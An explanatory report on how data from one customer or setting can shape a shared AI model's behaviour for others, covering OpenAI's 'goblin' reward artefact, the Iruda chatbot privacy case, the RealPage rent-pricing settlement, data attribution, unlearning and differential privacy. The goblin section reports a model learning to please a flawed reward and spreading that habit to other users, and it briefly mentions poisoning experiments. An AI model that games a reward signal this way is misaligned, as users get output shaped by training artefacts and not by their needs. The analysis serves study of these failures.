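In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI noticed that its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The source was a reward that OpenAI had designed for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT, rather than any customer's data. The case matters for customers of a shared model because OpenAI traced the behaviour from that setting to people who had never selected it.

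The first clue came with GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common. Responses with the Nerdy personality made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with creatures higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, and the reward had evidently come to count goblins as a sign of it.

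That explained the goblins in Nerdy conversations but not the third that appeared elsewhere. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, so it tracked the words during training both with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, though they started much lower without the instructions. This would explain why the words were concentrated in Nerdy conversations but also spread to others.

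The habit could also return through the training data. Vendors often train a model, or a later one, to imitate answers the model has written. As the model mentioned goblins more often, more of these mentions entered the training data, and imitation strengthened the habit. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. A wider search also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

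OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction in Codex to suppress these mentions. A programmer using Codex could therefore have been affected by a chat personality that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

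This trace is more convincing than the one for GPT-4o because OpenAI measured which answers the reward favoured. It is still not a full test, which would require training the same model without the reward and counting how often it mentions goblins. Something else in the same training could have made the words more common in both conditions.

The experiments with hidden traits left doubt about whether a habit spreads beyond the instructions it was learned under, because a model that had picked up a love of wolves showed little of it once the researchers removed the instructions it had trained with. The goblin habit in OpenAI's model was much less confined to the instructions that had produced it. A vendor that rewarded answers written under the shoe shop's instructions might therefore spread the shop's habits to other customers in the same way. However, OpenAI wrote both the setting and the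 reward in the goblin case, so the case does not yet show that a customer's instructions would have this effect.

### Private messages in a South Korean chatbot

In an older case from South Korea, the data was people's own conversations. People gave Science of Love, an app run by the company Scatter Lab, their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, to find out how their partners felt about them. In December 2020 the company released Iruda, a chatbot with the character of a twenty-year-old woman. Users soon noticed replies containing what looked like real names and addresses, and Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021.

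South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission announced its findings that April. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people to develop the chatbot, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. Iruda chose its replies from about 100 million sentences the company had stored, all written by women in their twenties. The app's privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but the commission decided that logging in did not amount to consent to this use of the messages. It imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

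The evidence is much stronger for Iruda than for GPT-4o, because a regulator examined what the company had done and the sentences Iruda sent to strangers were stored in a database. Half of each conversation also came from someone who may never have installed the app, such as the partner whose feelings the user was asking about.

But the case offers limited evidence about learning, because Iruda selected its replies from a database of stored sentences. The private messages may not have come from the model's weights, and deleting the database would have stopped those replies without any retraining. Scatter Lab also owned both products, so the case does not involve separate business customers. It is still an early example of a service harming people with data they had given to another service.

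### RealPage and the landlords

The case most similar to that of the shoe shop and the bicycle shop concerns apartment rents. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords who compete with one another. Renters overpay if the recommendations are too high.

RealPage's main product, AI Revenue Management, uses three predictive models. One estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a particular building. The other two estimate how likely a current tenant is to renew an expiring lease, one before the landlord approves a new rent and one after. The software combines these estimates with other inputs to work out supply and demand at the building and recommends a price.

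In August 2024 the federal government and eight states sued RealPage. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*, the complaint alleges that competing landlords agreed to give the company nonpublic information, which it used both to train and to run its software. The information included applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. Much of it came directly from the programs landlords use for their leases and accounts, so a landlord could contribute by doing its normal paperwork.

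The complaint alleged that this broke US antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain competition. It objected to the sharing of sensitive data and to features that could keep rents up. For example, the software did not recommend rents below a floor based on competitors' data, but it could recommend rents above the corresponding ceiling. The government also accused RealPage of using its data to maintain a monopoly, with about 80% of the market for this kind of software.

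#### The landlords as contributors and recipients

In January 2025 the government added to the suit six large landlords that together operated more than 1.3 million apartments (U.S. Department of Justice, *Justice Department Sues Six Large Landlords for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*). The case against them rests on both the data they supplied and the recommendations they received. Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, allegedly supplied confidential records that influenced its competitors' rents and received recommendations influenced by its competitors' records (U.S. Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2026).

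The government alleges that these landlords, unlike a shop that has overlooked a default setting, understood that the software was likely to align their prices. It also alleges that some of them exchanged information directly. For example, it says that Greystar, the country's largest landlord, told its competitor Camden about recent renewal rates and its plans for the next quarter. If that is true, the software was one of several ways they shared information.

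#### How strong is the evidence of an effect?

The government's public case relies heavily on how the software worked and on what people wrote about it. A RealPage executive told one landlord that it could use competitors' data to see when it could raise a rent by $50 that day instead of $10. Another landlord liked the product because it used other subscribers' data, and added, "That's classic price fixing". These remarks show what people expected the pooled data to do, but they don't measure its effect on rents.

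ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted the first lawsuits, reports that prosecutors cited a landlord who told RealPage it had started raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within eleven months. This is a before-and-after figure for a single landlord. Rents in the area may have been rising anyway, and the software may have raised prices by making better use of the landlord's own records. Isolating the effect of competitors' data would require running the software for the same buildings with and without that data.

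RealPage denies wrongdoing and argues that pooling data helped renters. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, points out that the nonpublic data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than advertised rents. He says the company's use of the data "has led to lower rents" and fewer vacancies (Rico, 2025, *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit*).

The argument has some merit, because landlords often advertise one rent and then offer a free month. Software that used only advertised rents would overestimate what competitors were getting and might recommend charging more. The government replies that landlords compete harder when they can't see each other's private figures. A landlord with several empty apartments may cut its rents for fear that a competitor will do so first, but it has less reason to if the software already reflects what the competitor is doing. Both effects could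 be real, and which is larger probably depends on how many landlords in a city use the same software. North Carolina's attorney general alleges that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

#### Separate rules for live pricing and training

In November 2025, RealPage and the federal government agreed on a settlement with separate rules for "runtime operation", when the software produces a recommendation, and "model training". The runtime rules restrict the input *x* of the function *f*(*x*, *w*), and the training rules restrict the data that may shape the weights *w*.

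| | Live pricing | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors' nonpublic data | Forbidden, with two exceptions | Allowed if at least 12 months old and not from an active lease |
| Competitors' nonpublic rents | Forbidden, with the same exceptions | Allowed only for the model that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer |
| Geography | Substitute data for a building with a short history must come from another metropolitan area | No effects narrower than a state for the three existing models, or narrower than the whole country for future ones |

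Suppose a building has seven empty apartments this week. Under the live-pricing rule, RealPage cannot use that private fact to recommend tomorrow's rent for a competing building across the street. Once the record is old enough, it may help to train a model of how demand generally changes when apartments stand empty. The competing building then gets a better model but no current information about the first building.

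The exceptions for live pricing are narrow. A landlord may use data from someone else's building in a different metropolitan area if the landlord's own building has less than two years of records and the landlord owns no comparable building. RealPage may also make limited use of survey data that it collected before 30 September 2024.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that twelve months is the most common length of a US lease and that only about 7% of leases run longer. Most year-old records therefore describe leases that have ended, and the condition about active leases covers most of the others. For simplicity, RealPage may treat a copy of its database as free of active leases once the copy is 16 months old.

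The geographic limit stops a model from learning, for example, that tenants in Charlotte will accept larger rent increases than tenants in Raleigh. RealPage may still learn an average for North Carolina for its three existing models. The government accepted this because states tend to be larger than the local markets named in its complaint. That reasoning is less convincing for a small state. The official Providence metropolitan area includes all of Rhode Island and part of Massachusetts, so a model with a separate setting for Rhode Island would be learning about an area smaller than one city's housing market.

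The settlement also covers models that RealPage had already trained. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) gave the company 180 days to retrain its models where necessary, so that all of them depend only on permitted data. Without this requirement, RealPage could have stopped using recent leases but kept selling models trained on them.

Apart from the old surveys, RealPage may not give one landlord's nonpublic data to another through its software, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". Atlassian and other vendors present removing names and combining records as their main protection for contributors. Those steps help a person who wants to stay unidentified, but they do little for a renter if landlords can still use the combined figures to work out how far they can raise the rent.

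A monitor will check RealPage's compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

#### Approval, and the cases that continue

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). A July court filing by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) refers to the final judgment as entered. RealPage paid no penalty to the federal government and did not admit wrongdoing. The company said the settlement formalised changes it had already made or planned, and Weissman described the settlement as the government's willingness to "bless the legality" of those changes.

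The approval ended only the federal case against RealPage. The states had not joined the settlement, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that RealPage argued the settlement had made their claims pointless. The court refused to dismiss the case, and nine states are continuing it (Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL ANNOUNCES COURT WIN IN CONTINUING ANTITRUST LAWSUIT AGAINST REALPAGE* (2026)). The ruling does not decide whether the states' allegations are true.

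Renters brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about fifty landlords. In October 2026 a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who rented from landlords using the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing. According to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court "has not decided who is right or wrong".

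Several landlords have also settled with the authorities. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, in addition to $50 million to renters. LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, and a judge approved that agreement in June 2026 (MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026)).

Some landlords have accepted stricter limits on training than RealPage did. Under the settlement proposed in July 2026, Willow Bridge could not use an outside product if its pricing algorithm had been trained on other landlords' data, however old that data was. It also could not pool data from the different property owners whose buildings it manages. RealPage may therefore be free to train a model on old pooled records and sell it, but Willow Bridge, one of its largest customers, could not use it.

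Lawyers are looking to the case for guidance on other pricing software. In *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, Albertson, Ensign and colleagues call the split between live prices and training a useful signal of where enforcement is heading, but warn that it is not an absolute safe harbour. New York has gone further and broadly banned rent-setting software that uses data from several unconnected landlords, even if the data is public.

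RealPage is the only one of these cases in which competing businesses supplied the data, shared a system and received its results. But it would be poor evidence about the effects of training, because before the settlement RealPage used competitors' data both as a live input and to train its models. A court could find that the pooled data had raised rents without anyone knowing how much of the rise came from training. The software also outputs a price, which affects a renter much more directly than a slightly different sentence from a chatbot would.

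### Amazon's warning and the exposed benchmarks

Two other episodes often appear in discussions of shared models, but both are much weaker evidence.

In January 2023 *Business Insider* reported on internal Amazon messages in which a company lawyer told employees not to give ChatGPT confidential information, because OpenAI might train on what they typed. The lawyer also mentioned having already seen answers that closely matched existing material. People have since taken this to mean that ChatGPT had learned Amazon's secrets from Amazon's staff.

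The dates make it unlikely that ChatGPT had learned from Amazon employees' prompts. It had been public for less than two months, and OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022. The prompts would have had to enter a later round of training and reach the public version within weeks. The model could have learned similar material from the web, where programmers discuss companies' interview questions and publish code, or it could have produced a common solution by itself. The lawyer's message contained no examples that outsiders could check against a control model, the method Google's researchers used in their study of memorised programs. The warning was sensible, since OpenAI's terms allowed training on such prompts, but it isn't evidence that anyone received Amazon's data.

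The other episode concerns benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. A model trained on the questions and answers will score higher than its ability warrants. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 255 papers that used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and identified which researchers had entered test material into services whose terms let OpenAI train on it. Over about a year, those researchers had exposed some 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks.

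If OpenAI trained on those examples, the people affected would include any company that later chose a model because of its inflated scores. The review carefully documents the exposure and shows that many people can contribute data without meaning to. But it could not establish whether OpenAI had used the examples, which only OpenAI could have checked, and it did not measure a change in any model's score.

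### No confirmed case between business customers

As of December 2026, no court, regulator, vendor or researcher appears to have publicly confirmed that one business customer's data harmed another through a shared language model. The closest evidence comes from Cursor's faulty rewards, which were the vendor's own mistake, and from the poisoning experiments, in which researchers acted as customers.

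The absence of a known case is somewhat reassuring, because if one customer's data regularly caused serious and obvious failures for others, somebody would probably have traced one by now. The main makers of language models mostly exclude business customers' data from training by default, which removes many opportunities for one customer's data to affect another. Where vendors do pool data, filters and other customers' contributions should keep most customers' individual effects small.

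It is much weaker evidence about small or occasional harms. When the bicycle shop's chatbot gives a wrong answer about returns, the error looks like the mistakes language models make every day. The shop doesn't know who else uses the service or what they contributed, and it may not know that the model has changed. OpenAI didn't proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle.

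The cases that came to light were unusually easy to notice. Hundreds of millions of people were exposed to GPT-4o's flattery and could compare their experiences. "Goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count, and OpenAI had records of all its model's responses, but it still took the company several months to find the cause. A slight tendency to recommend expensive boots would be much harder to notice, because no single word would reveal it.

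A small business would also struggle to detect a harmful change with its own records. Suppose its chatbot answers 1% of questions about returns wrongly, and an update doubles this to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test at the 5% level, the shop would need the following number of questions from before the update, and as many again from after it:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98] / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

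If the shop handles fifty chats a day and a tenth of them concern returns, it would need about fifteen months to collect each set. Someone would have to check every answer, and the vendor would probably have changed the model again long before the shop finished.

A large customer could collect enough questions in a few days to detect a higher error rate after an update, and a vendor could do it in minutes. But neither could tell from the error rate alone whose data was responsible. A vendor that traced the problem to one customer would have little commercial reason to publish the finding, and its confidentiality agreements might prevent it from naming the customer.

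## Tracing a behaviour to its source and removing it

Suppose the bicycle shop's chatbot starts telling shoppers they have thirty days to return a bicycle, although the shop allows sixty. The owner suspects the rule came from another shop's data and asks the vendor to find the source and remove it. The vendor must work out whose data changed the answer, then change the weights without making the model worse for other customers.

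### Retraining without one customer

The ideal test for a cross-customer effect is to retrain the model without the shoe shop's data and see whether the bicycle shop's answers change. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes it as typically infeasible because of the computing it takes. A vendor with ten thousand customers would need ten thousand extra training runs to check them all.

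Even one suspect can be expensive to check, because training involves chance and two runs on identical data give slightly different models. Suppose the share of answers that mention thirty days varies between runs with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and the shoe shop's data adds 0.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% level, the vendor would need this many runs with the data, and as many again without it:

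*n* ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² ≈ 390

A vendor can save money by repeating only the last stage of training, provided the customer data entered only there. This works for imitation, where the records stay the same whatever the model does, but not for live training of the kind Cursor uses for Tab. Without the shoe shop's clicks in Monday's update, Tuesday's users would have seen different suggestions, and nobody knows which they would have accepted.

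The test can also miss every source of a behaviour. If three shops all taught the model the same rule, removing any one shop's data may change nothing. The vendor would have to remove the data from all three together, which requires suspecting the right group first.

### Influence functions

The best-known substitute estimates the result of leaving a record out without retraining. It starts from the finished model and calculates how the weights would shift if one training record counted slightly less, then how that shift would affect a particular answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

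*I*(*z*, *z*′) = ∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

- *z* is a training record, such as one of the shoe shop's conversations.
- *z*′ is the behaviour to explain, such as the bicycle shop's question with the answer it received.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability.
- ∇*L* is the gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how the loss changes when that weight changes. The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up.
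- *H* is the Hessian, a table showing how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts a push on the weights into the distance they would move.

Dividing *I* by the number of training records gives an estimate of how much the loss on *z*′ would change if the vendor removed *z*. A positive score means the record supported the answer.

In a toy model, a single weight *w* stands for the usual return period in days, and the loss on a record that gives *y* days is ½(*w* − *y*)². After training on 1,000 records, *w* is their average, 40. One record, from the shoe shop, gives 30 days, while the bicycle shop's correct answer is 60. The two gradients are 40 − 30 = 10 and 40 − 60 = −20, and *H* is 1, so *I* is 10 × (−20) = −200. Removing the shoe shop's record should therefore change the bicycle shop's loss by −200/1,000 = −0.2, a slight improvement.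 Recalculating the average without that record gives an actual change in loss of −0.20015.

The estimate is this good because the toy model sits exactly at its lowest loss and its loss has a simple shape. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, as Sindlinger and colleagues point out, and the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer estimates the effect of leaving a record out. The Hessian is also too large to use exactly, with a billion times a billion entries for a model with a billion weights, so every practical method approximates it.

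Sindlinger's team tested three approximations on models for which they knew more about which training data caused a behaviour than a vendor normally would. They searched the training data for all the sentences they could find that showed a certain grammatical pattern or linked two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They trained one model with those sentences and one without, and kept the questions that only the first model got right. Then they checked whether the approximations gave those sentences high scores.

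The methods did much better on grammar than on facts. For the pattern in sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were matches. For facts, the best result was 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia model, one leading method mostly picked sentences that named only half of the fact, for instance Paris without France. Those sentences may have helped the model, since it learns about Paris from all of them. But a vendor that used such a ranking to find who taught the model the thirty-day rule might accuse shops that had only mentioned returns. Sindlinger and colleagues list "unwarranted blame" among the risks of relying on these scores.

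Deleting source text may not remove the behaviour linked to it. In the same experiment, removing fact-bearing sentences from Wikipedia before training lowered accuracy on facts with enough support in the text by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%. Some answers improved. The model had previously got the Czech capital wrong, but could correctly choose Prague once "Warsaw" was no longer a rival answer.

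### Text search and newer methods

Ordinary keyword search can outperform influence methods on some tasks. BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Earlier research that Sindlinger and colleagues review found BM25 better than influence methods at retrieving documents that state a given fact. In their own test, BM25 found one grammatical pattern perfectly, because the pattern depends on words like "himself", but it did worse than the best influence method on most of the other patterns.

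Text search takes little compute and anyone can check its results, but it doesn't distinguish text that caused a behaviour from text that happens to match it. If four hundred shops have a help page that says "thirty days", BM25 will find all four hundred without showing which ones changed the model's weights.

Researchers have greatly reduced the resources needed to run influence methods. A gradient has one number for each of the model's weights, so for a model with 70 billion weights, one record's gradient takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Methods therefore store compressed gradients. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses as little as a twentieth of the storage of an earlier method while matching or exceeding its quality. Its tests covered models of up to 70 billion weights, far larger than GPT-2, and collections of up to 3.8 million examples. Cursor's Tab handles about a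 hundred times that many requests every day.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) works backwards from a model's answer. It trains one copy of the model towards the answer and another away from it, then looks for the training records whose loss differs most between the two copies. The vendor doesn't need a Hessian, but still has to run every candidate record through both copies.

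*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the two main ways researchers evaluate data attribution methods. One checks whether a method ranks known supporting documents first. The other retrains models on random subsets of the data and checks whether the method's scores predict how those models behave. The retraining check is more relevant to a dispute between customers because it tests how the data affected the model rather than what the data resembled.

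*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports their claim and ignore negative results from others. Both the bicycle shop and the vendor would have a motive to do this. A ranking from a single method is best treated as a list of possible sources, which the vendor then tests by retraining the model without the top-ranked ones.

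### When the records have changed form

All of these methods assume that the vendor can still find a record and tell whose it was, but ordinary processing often destroys that link before training starts.

Aggregation deliberately removes the link between data and the customer it came from. If a vendor merges the shoe shop's phrases with those of a thousand other businesses and keeps only the totals, an influence score can show that a total mattered but not how much of it came from the shop. The merging that protects the shop from identification would also keep the vendor from finding the shop's share. Atlassian, for example, lets customers choose a region for their data, but its *Understand data contribution* explains that the company cannot apply this choice to in-app data that it has aggregated so far that it is no longer associated with individual customers.

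When the shoe shop's thumbs-up reaches the main model only through a reward model, the shop's record never appears in the main model's training data, so it can't be found there by text search. An influence calculation would have to follow the effect through two models, and errors in the first estimate would carry into the second. OpenAI traced its goblins through a reward, but it compared a handful of its own reward signals, not the millions of ratings that might underlie one.

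Synthetic data causes a similar problem. Suppose a vendor has a model write a thousand practice conversations in the style of real ones, then trains only on those. Attribution may correctly identify the practice conversation that taught the thirty-day rule, but the vendor won't know which shop's log it was based on unless somebody recorded that when the conversation was written. Deleting the shop's log would leave all thousand practice conversations in place.

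### Four ways to remove an influence

Filtering takes the least work of the removal methods. The vendor excludes the shop's records, or everything on a subject, from the next round of training, but the model now in service doesn't change. The vendor can test the filter by searching the new training set for the excluded material, or by planting marked records and checking that none get through.

Rolling back restores an earlier version of the model. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in about a day. The vendor needs a saved version from before the data first entered training, and rolling back loses every improvement made since. That loss is small if the fault came from last week's update, but if the shoe shop joined two years ago, hardly anybody would want the model from before then. As part of the test, the vendor has to show from its records that the saved version predates the data.

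Full retraining means building the model again without the records. It gives the strongest assurance that their influence is gone, as long as the vendor also removes everything derived from them, including reward models and synthetic examples, which would otherwise bring that influence back. The vendor can then check whether the new model still completes the shop's text or repeats its rule, though the model may have learned the rule from other shops' data.

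Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights to try to get the same result. The simplest version runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less probable, usually while training on other material to preserve the model's abilities. Ideally, the model would then behave like one that never saw the data. Testing this directly would require building that second model, which the vendor is trying to avoid, so most tests only check whether the unwanted answers are gone and the rest of the model still works.

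### Forgotten material that returns

A model can pass those tests and still retain the material it was meant to forget. To check, researchers briefly fine-tune it on that material, or on something related, and see how quickly the old answers return.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on four open models, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. On three of them, the models regained the most accuracy after the unlearning methods that had looked best beforehand. In the worst case, two methods had pushed the Zephyr model's accuracy close to guessing, and relearning raised it by 28 and 27 percentage points. With a third method, accuracy rose by 17 points, but that method had also reduced the model's general accuracy to 26%, which the same fine-tuning raised to 55%. Some of the apparent recovery of hazardous knowledge therefore came from repairing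 the model's general ability.

Newer methods have the same weakness to different degrees. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on one combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, and the next-best method scored 0.83, but both did worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material.

If a model reproduces a removed text after being fine-tuned on it, that is weak evidence that the model still held the text, because fine-tuning can teach a model a text it has never seen. One way to check is to give the same fine-tuning to a model that never saw the material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison. Models treated with three common unlearning methods recovered the material rapidly. The paper's own method resisted recovery better but still fell short of full retraining.

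The other is to retrain the model on some of the forgotten material and test it on the rest. In *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), researchers made a model forget facts about five topics and retrained it on two. It then answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps of training, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. This is the best evidence that unlearning can last, because the model regained little beyond what it was retrained on. With a competing method designed to resist relearning, the score rose to 58%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that, among models that had forgotten equally well, those using its added technique could recover less.

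Unlearned material can return to a shared model through ordinary further training. The vendor keeps training on other customers' conversations, some of them on the same subjects, and it may sell private fine-tunes to customers who choose their own training data. It would hardly matter if the shoe shop's return policy came back, since other shops have the same one, but the return of a formula for wholesale discounts would be more serious. The shop should ask whether the vendor tested its unlearning against later fine-tuning, as well as whether the model now declines to answer.

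### What vendors promise after an opt-out

Atlassian makes an unusually strong promise to customers who opt out or delete an app or site. It says it will remove the in-app data from its shared training sets within 30 days and the corresponding content attributes within 90. It also says it will "retrain any models previously trained on that data".

Neither that page nor Atlassian's FAQ sets a deadline for the retraining. UC Today's *Atlassian Ties AI Data Collection Controls to Subscription Tier* (2026) reported that it would happen within 90 days, but Atlassian's pages give that period only for deleting metadata. The trade publication may have confused the two. A customer that cares about the date should get it in writing, because without a deadline Atlassian could retrain at the next scheduled update or years later and still keep its promise.

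The promise also doesn't cover aggregated data, such as common patterns. Atlassian may keep this data for years, so a retrained model could learn from it again. Only Enterprise customers can switch off metadata, so most others could trigger its deletion only by deleting the app or site.

Other companies mostly promise to stop using the data in future:

| Company | Data already stored | Models already trained |
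|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Removed in 30 or 90 days, except aggregated data | Retrained, with no stated deadline |
| Anthropic, consumer plans | Not used in future training runs | Unchanged, as is training already under way |
| OpenAI, consumer services | No commitment; the promise covers new conversations | No commitment |
| LinkedIn | Not used to train content-generating models in future | Unchanged |

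The differences matter most for someone who opts out late. In *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic promises to exclude previously stored chats from future training, apart from conversations flagged for safety, but says that stored chats remain in models it has already trained. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises only that "new conversations will not be used", which leaves the status of earlier conversations unclear. LinkedIn says that opting out does not affect training that has already taken place (quoted in Fortune, 2024, and Windows Latest, 2025).

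Promises that apply only to future use are weaker than Atlassian's but easier to believe, because a company can stop feeding data into training by changing a filter. No customer can see whether Atlassian retrains every affected model each time a customer leaves, and with about 300,000 organisations on its cloud products, customers will be leaving all the time. A sensible way to keep the promise would be to retrain on a regular schedule, leaving out everyone who had opted out since the last round. The schedule would then be the most important term, but it is missing from the pages.

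### Limiting influence before training

Removal is much easier if the vendor has planned for it. A vendor that gave the shoe shop a private fine-tune, for instance, can delete it without changing anything for the bicycle shop. Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, lets customers opt out by email from training the shared models behind search and recommendations. After that, a customer's data improves only its own workspace. The customer keeps every feature, though Slack warns that the shared models will probably work slightly less well for that team.

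A vendor that does pool data can keep a provenance log, which records where each training example came from, which other examples were derived from it and which versions of the model used it. The vendor can then roll back to a version that didn't use the problem data, or retrain without one customer's data. However, the log conflicts with the usual practice of removing identities early. Identifying each customer by a random code, with the key stored separately, would reduce the conflict but not end it, because anyone with the key could link the records back to the customer.

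Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits every contributor's influence from the start. During training, the vendor shrinks any record's gradient that exceeds a fixed size, then adds random noise to the combined update. The result satisfies a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible models,

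Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome, and *δ* is a small extra allowance, normally far below one in a million. *S* can be any set of models a customer worries about, such as those that tell bicycle buyers they have thirty days. Suppose training without one record has a 1% chance of producing such a model. With *ε* = 1, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, plus *δ*. The guarantee holds whatever the record contains, so nobody has to trace the behaviour to a record afterwards.

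This guarantee covers a single record, but a customer can contribute many. If the shoe shop contributes *k* records, the factor becomes *e*^(*kε*), and the *δ* term grows too. At *ε* = 1, two records can raise the 1% to 7.4%, and four can raise it to 55%. With five, the limit exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer restricts the probability at all. To hold a week's 250 chats to *ε* = 1 by this rule, the vendor would need an *ε* of 0.004 for each chat.

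It is better to define the two datasets as differing in everything one customer contributed. The vendor then caps each customer's total effect on an update and adds enough noise to hide a contribution of that size. This protects the shop as a business, and it would also limit a customer who was trying to poison the model. The noise harms the model more than it would if it only had to hide single records, because a vendor may have billions of records but only a few thousand customers to average it over. The cap also discards most of what the model could learn from the largest customers.

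Differential privacy reduces accuracy even when the guarantee covers only short pieces of text. Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion weights released in 2025, had an *ε* of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, and Google said it was about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Few businesses would pay for a support chatbot that far behind. Differential privacy is more practical for a narrow model, such as a spam filter, or for briefly fine-tuning a model trained on public text.

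### Orders to delete models

Regulators have sometimes required companies to destroy a model as well as the data behind it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, first did this in 2019, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). Its order required Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms that originated "in whole or in part" from data wrongly collected from Facebook users.

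The January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo app that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, set the pattern for later cases. Everalbum had to delete the photos, the numerical descriptions of faces taken from them, and any models or algorithms developed with the wrongly obtained data. It had ninety days to destroy the models. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, explained at the time that deleting only the photos would let a company keep what it had gained by taking them, because it would still have the model.

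Such orders became more common over the next few years. CyberScoop describes one against an education technology company that had collected data on children as young as kindergarten age. Companies agreed to most of these orders in settlements, and the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not have ordered. The limits of this power therefore remain largely untested.

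The FTC has recently been more reluctant to order deletion. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over photos and personal details that OkCupid had given to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement forbids the companies from misrepresenting how they handle data, but *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that it requires no payment or deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion either. Commissioner Mark Meador said the same day that deleting data and algorithms was among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available.

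Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had destroyed three million photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) notes that some Democrats had criticised the settlement as too weak. Public pressure led to the deletion, which the order had not achieved, about twelve years after Clarifai obtained the photos.

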